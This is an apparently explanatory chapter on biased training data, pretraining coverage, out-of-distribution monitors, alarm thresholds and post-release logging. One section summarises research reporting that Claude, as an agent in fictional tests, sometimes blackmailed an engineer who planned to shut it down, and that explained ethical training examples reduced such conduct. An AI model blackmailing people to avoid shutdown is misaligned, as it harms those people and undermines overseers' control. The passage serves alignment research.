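| Gemma 3 (27B) | 74.9% | 96.0% | 75.6% | 84.4% |

Every model did best in English. But Gemma did better in Swahili than in Japanese, which is much more common on the web, so a language's share of web text can't be the only cause of the differences in performance.

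The effect of a shortage also depends on the task. Sarashina2.2, a small model with an estimated 21.3% of its pretraining text in Japanese, solved 60.4% of the mathematics problems in Japanese. A Qwen 2.5 model ten times its size, from a series with an estimated 0.8% Japanese text, solved 76.0%. On one set of questions about Japanese culture, the small model scored 52.0% and the large one 26.8%. Across the models tested, mathematics and general knowledge in Japanese improved with the total amount of training, while cultural knowledge improved with the amount of training on Japanese text. Arithmetic is the same in every language, so a model can learn it mostly from English, but English text contains much less about local customs. A company that tests a model only with translated English questions can therefore miss gaps in its cultural knowledge.

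### INCONVENIENT: biased samples of tabular data

Pretraining might also help with a small, biased dataset by supplying knowledge that contradicts it. For example, a language model pretrained on text about the harms of smoking might detect the error in a hospital sample where smokers happen to be healthier. In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this idea, with 80 data tables for predicting a number and 120 for predicting a category. In this benchmark, the population stays the same and only the training sample is biased, whereas Liu and colleagues' tabular study moved models between places and periods.

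The researchers randomly split each table into training and test halves and fit a linear model to the training half. The model's coefficients describe how its prediction changes with each input. The researchers then select training rows that distort a chosen input's coefficient by making it up to five times as large, shrinking it to as little as a fifth of its size, or reversing its sign.

To do this, they score each row i by how strongly it pushes the coefficient in the desired direction. For a single input and a numerical outcome, the score is

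s_i = (y_i − ŷ_i) · x_i · w,

where y_i is the true outcome, ŷ_i is the linear model's prediction, x_i is the input, and w is 1 or −1 depending on the desired direction. Suppose larger houses cost more, and the goal is to reverse this. With size measured from the average and w = −1, large houses that sold for less than predicted get high scores, and so do small houses that sold for more. The program starts with the highest-scoring rows, refits the linear model, and adds more rows until the coefficient has changed as required. If it never does, the researchers discard the attempt.

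Selection therefore depends on both the input and the outcome, which is the hardest kind of selection to correct for. A validation set drawn from the selected rows has the same distortion.

The researchers trained seven kinds of model. Four of them, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests, combine many decision trees. The other three were a small neural network, a linear model (logistic or ridge regression, depending on the task) and TabPFN, a network pretrained for tables. None of the seven is a language model or uses the meaning of the column names. The researchers tested each model on the untouched half of the table and compared its results with those of the same kind of model trained on the ordinary training half.

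| Task | Biased training samples | Average loss, by model | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category | 6,489 | 0.18 to 0.24 AUC | 20% to 29% |
| Predicting a number | 8,970 | 0.35 to 0.45 R² | 53% to 82% |

R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. For ridge regression, it fell from 0.52 to about 0.10. (The paper's conclusion gives the overall loss as 20% to 45%, which doesn't match these figures.)

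The researchers kept only samples that reduced performance by at least 0.1, and removed those that added no further loss beyond that from similar samples. These losses therefore don't measure how often biased samples do harm, or how much harm a typical one does. The number of retained samples also differs between models in the detailed results, so small differences between the models' averages don't show which model is more robust.

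Part of the loss may also come from having less data. A biased sample could start with as little as a tenth of the training half, while the comparison model learned from all of it. Training a comparison model on a random sample of the same reduced size would separate the effect of bias from the effect of having less data.

Another analysis covers 27 tables for which every setting produced a usable sample. Distorting the most informative inputs lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.11 or R² by 0.18 to 0.29 on average, while distorting the least informative ones lowered AUC by less than 0.04 and R² by less than 0.07. Some of these averages are below 0.1, so this analysis must include milder samples than the main results do. Changing the size of the distortion had no consistent effect. Selecting rows to change one coefficient also changed the others, by a median of 26% to 61% when predicting numbers and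 by more than 100% when predicting categories.

The benchmark's only test of a language model was indirect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the coefficients from 300 biased samples and asked which looked suspicious. On average, its top five picks included 37.4% of the five coefficients that had changed most, compared with 16.8% for random guessing. The model has some relevant knowledge, but it would miss most of the distortions. It made no predictions for the test rows, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a language model would lose less accuracy than the other models.

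### Training a model's conduct on a narrow sample

After pretraining, developers train a language model on examples of how it should behave, such as refusing a harmful request. These examples are a sample of the situations the model will meet in use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in the sample that the AI company Anthropic used to train its Claude 4 models. Nearly all the examples meant to prevent harm were ordinary chats, although the models could also work as agents that use tools such as email.

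In one set of tests with fictional scenarios, Claude acted as an agent and sometimes used unethical means to protect itself or pursue its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the chats it was trained on had not taught it how to behave in such situations, so it fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. It also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

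To add the missing cases, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the AI behaved well. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have overestimated the improvement.

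Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, looked quite different from the test. This set improved the test result as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, with 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 85 million. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misconduct in the audit. In a separate experiment, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary chat examples helped somewhat.

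Besides variety, the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the company's principles, the misconduct rate was 19%. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models from 2025, and Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out misconduct in other situations. The practical lesson for developers is to keep some kinds of situation out of conduct training and use them only for testing, as the pedestrian detector's developers do with whole trips.

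### Checking coverage without access to the data

Developers can sort 10,000 frames they collected themselves by condition, but if they build on a commercial model, they often can't learn even roughly what its training data contained. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, so outsiders couldn't check the company's analysis of how much they overlapped with the test sets. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compared models from OpenAI and Google in Hausa, which has international news services, and Fongbe, which has little text online. The researchers considered training data the most plausible reason for the differences between models and languages, but they couldn't test this because neither company discloses how much text it used in each language.

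Takase and Honda's method can partly substitute for a published language mix. For Llama 2, one of the few models with a published mix, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the published ranking at 0.77 to 0.80. This supports the estimated ranking more than the exact percentages. The correlation fell to about 0.6 for versions trained further after pretraining, which are the versions most people use.

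Detecting whether a model has seen particular test images is also difficult. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), Park, Cai and colleagues deliberately trained open models on test images and found that existing detection methods failed or gave inconsistent results. Their own method changes the meaning of the test items in a controlled way and checks whether the model's performance drops. It can reveal memorised test cases, but a model that passes may still have seen thousands of similar images.

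Public data can be too large to inspect. For the 2024 study of CLIP, researchers labelled 19,000 random images by hand from a collection of 200 million. That is enough to estimate how common sketches are, but not to find rare kinds of image. If one image in a million shows a snowy street at night, the collection contains about 200 of them, and the sample has only a 2% chance of including one. Classifiers can sort every image, but they misclassify some. Depending on how strict they made their classifiers, the researchers estimated the share of renditions at 7.9% or 13.9%, a difference of about 12 million images.

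*OODBench* (2026) adds that, for models trained on such varied data, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is poorly defined. A developer can still measure a pretrained model's error on labelled cases from each deployment condition, as with any other model. If the model reliably finds pedestrians on enough snowy nights, it doesn't matter whether its pretraining data included any such nights. A large pretraining collection is weak evidence that the model will work in conditions nobody has tested.

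## Handling unfamiliar inputs after release

Before release, developers can measure a model's error only in conditions they thought of or happened to record. After release, a car that uses the model may encounter other conditions, such as wildfire smoke or a carnival parade. Many developers therefore add a monitor, a program that scores how familiar each input looks. When the score falls below a threshold, the system stops relying on the model and does something else, such as slowing the car.

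### Three scores for familiarity

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, take the largest softmax probability and treat the input as unfamiliar if that probability is low. The probability is misleading by itself, since one of their networks, which recognised handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But the network was usually even more confident on real digits, and when a digit was paired with a noise image, the digit got the higher score 90% of the time. The method worked less well when unfamiliar inputs were close to the training data. When a program that labelled parts of speech was trained on newspaper text, newspaper words scored higher than words from tweets in 80% of pairs, but higher than words from blogs in only 61%,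 where guessing would give 50%.

Softmax discards the overall size of the class scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the size by calculating an energy,

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i),

where z_i is the score for class i. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same confidence as scores of 10 and 9, namely 73%, but −E is 2.3 for the smaller pair and 10.3 for the larger. Training tends to enlarge the scores on familiar inputs, so a low −E suggests an unfamiliar one. In an example from a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, confidence was 1.00 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while −E was 11.2 and 7.1.

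A third approach measures distance in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proceed as follows:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record their features f(x) from a late layer.
2. Calculate the average features μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class averages.
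3. For a new input, calculate min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.
4. Treat the input as unfamiliar if this distance is large.

The matrix Σ makes each deviation count relative to the usual spread. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to the result for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.36 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

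This method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that they often don't, and used the distance to the k-th nearest training case instead (the 50th, in the experiment below). They compared all four scores on one network, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images:

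| Score | House numbers wrongly accepted | Textures wrongly accepted | Scenes wrongly accepted | Average over five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| Energy | 54% | 55% | 43% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9% | 23% | 84% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28% | 27% | 48% | 29% |

Nearest neighbours did best on average, but Mahalanobis distance was far better at rejecting house numbers and far worse at rejecting scenes. A developer who can't predict which unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't be sure which score will work best.

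### Thresholds and the cost of false alarms

Developers usually set the threshold with familiar data alone, so that the monitor accepts a chosen share, often 95%. The remaining 5% are false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the frames the pedestrian detector meets are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 frames, 100 are unfamiliar and 9,900 familiar, and two invented thresholds might perform like this:

| Familiar frames flagged | Unfamiliar frames flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Unfamiliar frames missed |
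|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90 | 495 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 60 | 50 | 40 |

With the 5% threshold, the monitor catches nine in ten unfamiliar frames, but only 15% of its alarms are correct. A car that checked one frame per second would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. The stricter threshold avoids about 445 false alarms but misses 30 more unfamiliar frames. The 5% threshold is therefore worth using only if a missed frame does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 0.1% of frames were unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of alarms at the 5% threshold would be correct.

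Bias in the sample can also affect the threshold. Suppose a monitor flags 3.2% of day frames and 40% of night frames. On data with 5% night frames, it flags 5% of all frames, as its developers intended. In deployment, where 30% of frames are night frames, it flags 14%.

### Unfamiliar inputs close to the training data

Monitors look much better when researchers test them on inputs that barely resemble the training data. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from ImageNet's own labelling errors. They collected 655 images that turned out to belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a freshwater fish that someone had labelled as an electric ray. They then tried 21 scores on a strong image classifier, EVA02-L, and reported the best score for each collection:

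| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted when 95% of familiar images are accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection screened for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

With 655 images, the last figure is uncertain by less than 4 points. All three figures are too favorable, because the best score was chosen after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose one beforehand. But Fi-ImageNet-1k is an extreme case, because all its images had already misled human annotators.

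Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models. They added names of objects outside the 1,000 classes and rejected images that matched those names better than the class names. When a language model suggested about 20 similar objects for each class, the best system still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it accepted 6%. The model's features therefore contained enough information to separate the images, but using it required knowing which unfamiliar objects would appear.

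*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls unfamiliar inputs that are close to the training data the hardest and most safety-relevant case, and warns that some tests of this case are contaminated. If researchers train a model on every class and then label one class "unfamiliar", the model has already seen that class, so the score doesn't measure how the monitor handles something new.

### Why "unfamiliar" does not mean "wrong"

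A monitor of familiarity is useful to the extent that the model fails on unfamiliar inputs and works on familiar ones. The two properties often come apart:

| | Detector finds the pedestrian | Detector misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A person crossing in daylight | A person half hidden by a parked van |
| Unfamiliar input | A person in light fog | A person on an unlit road |

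The detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear daytime images lost little accuracy in fog, so an alarm for every foggy frame would have been mostly unnecessary. Conversely, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a model usually gets even some of its training cases wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. They found that comparing monitors on unfamiliar inputs doesn't identify the one that catches errors best.

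In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the common scores don't reliably measure unfamiliarity either. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because its task didn't require telling them apart. As a result, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.537. Confidence is unreliable for a different reason, as it is low for familiar photographs that contain several objects and so have more than one correct label.

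One popular remedy is to train the model to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. In experiments by Li and colleagues, this improved the detection of most new kinds of object but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions by more than 10%. If trained this way, the pedestrian detector could give better warnings about unfamiliar inputs but miss more people at night.

It helps to decide what a monitor should check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses an aircraft's runway detector to illustrate three types of monitor, which check whether the system is inside its operational design domain (the conditions it is permitted to operate in), whether the input resembles the training data, or whether the model is likely to be wrong. A light sensor or a weather report may be enough to check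 the operating conditions, but developers normally need examples of model errors to predict them.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict when a YOLOv8 detector would miss people in a photograph. They ran the detector on 64,115 photographs containing people and labelled each one by whether the detector had missed anyone. The monitor, trained on these labels, compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. On new photographs of the same kind, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% of people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, at a 5% false alarm rate. Using each of three unfamiliarity scores in place of the monitor raised the figure only to between 65% and 66%.

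Most of that advantage disappeared under distribution shift. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people in images the monitor accepted, compared with 67% to 68% when the same three scores were used instead. Averaged over six kinds of shift, including cartoons and sketches, it found 34.2% with the monitor and 30% to 33% with the scores. A monitor trained on familiar failures is therefore good at catching similar ones, but offers weak protection against unforeseen conditions. A monitor can also raise these percentages just by rejecting crowded scenes, so a buyer should ask how many images it rejects.

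### Restricting a model to the patients it suits

Developers can limit a model to cases like those in its biased sample instead of correcting the sample. In *Sample selection bias in machine learning for healthcare* (2025), Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues propose this for studies in which some patients' outcomes are missing, for instance because the patients stopped attending. Their method, T-Net, uses two neural networks. A selection network, trained on the records of both included and excluded patients, predicts whether a patient would have been in the study. A risk network, trained on the included patients, predicts the risk of disease. For a new patient, the system uses the risk network only if the selection network classifies the patient as similar to those included. Otherwise it refers the patient to a clinician. A variant called MT-Net does both tasks in one network with shared early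 layers, which helps when data are scarce.

Nobody knows the outcomes of patients who really dropped out, so Chauhan and colleagues simulated the selection. They used an artificial dataset, 70,692 survey records for predicting diabetes, and 20,352 Mexican records for predicting COVID-19. They had first removed incomplete COVID-19 records, which is itself a form of selection. They excluded 5% to 40% of patients and compared each method's AUC with that of an ideal version restricted to patients who belonged to the study population.

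| Dataset | Average loss when the bias is ignored | Largest gap between T-Net and the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 3% | 0.005 AUC |
| COVID-19 | 2% | 0.002 AUC |

On the artificial data, ignoring the bias reduced performance by over 7% on average. Several methods of correcting the bias, including one that filled in the missing outcomes, sometimes did worse than ignoring it. The corrected models also did much worse for excluded patients than for included ones. The average difference was 5% to 8% for COVID-19, 15% to 33% for diabetes and 43% to 56% on the artificial data.

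The comparison favours T-Net because the researchers scored it only on the patients it accepted and scored the correction methods on everyone. T-Net uses the same risk network as the method that ignores the bias, so it predicts each patient's risk no more accurately than that method does. Its higher score comes from leaving out patients who are harder to predict. A fairer test would let every method decline the same number of patients.

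The artificial data are also an extreme case. The researchers included a patient only if a second, unrelated rule was wrong about the outcome, so the rule was right for every excluded patient. A model that learned to use the rule in reverse would fail badly on the excluded patients. Real dropout is unlikely to be this extreme, so the results on diabetes and COVID-19 are more informative.

The method assumes that a patient's recorded details explain who was included. It also requires the excluded patients' records. If a hospital has never recorded a certain kind of patient, the selection network has no examples of that kind either and may accept such patients.

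The disadvantages of this approach fall on the patients whom the system declines. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom live far away and often miss appointments. If the system declines 80 of these 200 and 20 of the other 800, then 40% of the distant patients get no prediction, compared with 2.5% of the others. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this could worsen inequality if the excluded patients belong to marginalised groups. They still prefer referring these patients to clinicians over giving them unreliable predictions or withholding the model from everyone, and argue that referral does not harm their care. That is true only if clinicians have time for the extra cases. The clinic should therefore report the share of each group that the system declines, along with its accuracy for the remaining patients.

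### Safe responses to an alarm

What a system can safely do after an alarm depends on how quickly someone needs an answer.

A program that reads X-rays can easily abstain by returning no result and leaving the case in the queue. A moving car can't defer its decision this way, and if its pedestrian detector merely withheld its bounding boxes, that would be no safer than missing the pedestrians. The detector needs a separate signal for "unknown", and the car needs a safe response to it, such as slowing down until it can stop within the range of its other sensors.

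**Handing over to a person** takes time and attention. At 100 km/h, a car covers 280 metres in the ten seconds a distracted driver might need to take over, so an alarm at the moment of danger comes too late. Hospitals have more time but limited staff. With the 5% threshold in the earlier example, 10,000 X-rays would produce 585 referrals, or 29 hours of work at three minutes each. If most are false alarms, staff may stop taking referrals seriously.

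**Using another sensor** helps only if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose the camera misses 20% of pedestrians at night and a thermal sensor misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 2% of pedestrians. If the thermal sensor misses only people the camera also misses, both miss 10%. The developers have to measure the joint miss rate at night because they can't calculate it from the two separate rates.

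A system that switches to another model for unfamiliar inputs needs a reliable way to tell when to switch. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge*, trained a classifier to send night frames to a night detector. It was right 94.5% of the time on their validation data, so it sent about one frame in 18 to the wrong detector. On simulated driving, adding the classifier and the night detector raised average precision only from 48.1% to 48.5%. Dusk frames need a separate test because they may suit neither model. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) combines a day detector with a night detector and includes 3,939 images from dawn and dusk in its tests.

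Forbidding a self-driving car to operate in a certain condition, such as at night, works if the car enforces the rule. The car can calculate sunset from its clock and GPS position, but it also needs a light sensor to detect darkness in tunnels and underground car parks. It should refuse a trip that would end after dark or arrange a handover before sunset. A ban protects people only from conditions that someone has identified, so the car still needs a monitor for unexpected ones.

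### What to log, and how delayed labels hide a decline

After release, the developers need records that let them measure error again. For a sample of cases, they should save:

- the input, with the time, place, sensor and model version
- the model's output and the monitor's score
- what the system or a person did next
- the outcome, and the date on which it became known
- the probability with which the logging rule selected the case

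These records are easier to search when they include measured conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) records the weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur for each driving image, and uses them to learn when a detector misperceives its surroundings. One failure it lists occurred on a motorway on a clear day, so a check for bad weather or darkness would have missed it.

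Many outcomes arrive late. Suppose a lender grants 1,000 loans a month and learns after six months which borrowers have defaulted. The default rate is 10% for loans granted up to June and 20% for loans granted from July. A report at the end of December still shows 10%, although the lender has already granted 6,000 loans with the higher default rate and will have 600 more defaults than it expects. When July's outcomes arrive in January, a twelve-month average rises only to 10.8%. Reporting each month's loans separately would show the jump to 20% in January, but no calculation can shorten the six-month wait for outcomes.

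Good and bad outcomes may also become known at different times. If a hospital uses a model to predict death within 28 days, it learns of a death on the day it happens but can't confirm survival until day 28. After one week, the only known outcomes are deaths. The hospital should therefore calculate the model's accuracy for patients admitted in a given period only after 28 days have passed for all of them.

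While they wait for outcomes, developers can run two-sample tests on the inputs and watch the monitor's alarm rate. A rise from 5% to 14% would suggest that the mix of inputs has changed, though such a change can be harmless. Developers of a pedestrian detector may never learn the outcome, because a person the detector missed usually walks on unharmed. They therefore have to pay annotators to label randomly chosen footage. With 2,000 independently sampled pedestrians a month, they could estimate a miss rate of 7.4% to within about 1.1 percentage points.

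### How a system biases its next training sample

Developers often retrain a model on data collected while it was in use, so the system's own decisions affect which data enter the sample. Suppose the pedestrian detector's monitor flags 3.2% of day frames and 40% of night frames, and the car stops recording whenever the driver takes over after an alarm. Night makes up 30% of driving but only 21% of the recorded frames, and the missing night frames are the ones the monitor rated least familiar. If the company retrains both the detector and the monitor on these recordings, the darkest streets will differ even more from the next version's training data.

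The same can happen with T-Net. If the hospital records outcomes only for patients who received a prediction, the patients it referred to clinicians will be missing from the next study too. The hospital should follow up both groups in the same way.

Saving only the flagged frames would cause the opposite bias by filling the sample with unusual scenes and leaving out familiar ones that the detector gets wrong. A company with limited storage can also save a random 1% of the other frames and give them more weight, as in the earlier example of video clips.

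A lender that retrains its model on accepted borrowers has the same problem, but it needs random approvals like Monedo's because better logging can't solve it. If the lender refuses 7,000 people and then approves a random 2% of them, it gets 140 labelled cases, each representing 50 refused applicants. At the default rates Monedo's data implied for refused applicants, 102 to 118 of the 140 would default. The lender can reduce its losses by making these loans smaller, provided that people repay small loans about as reliably as large ones.
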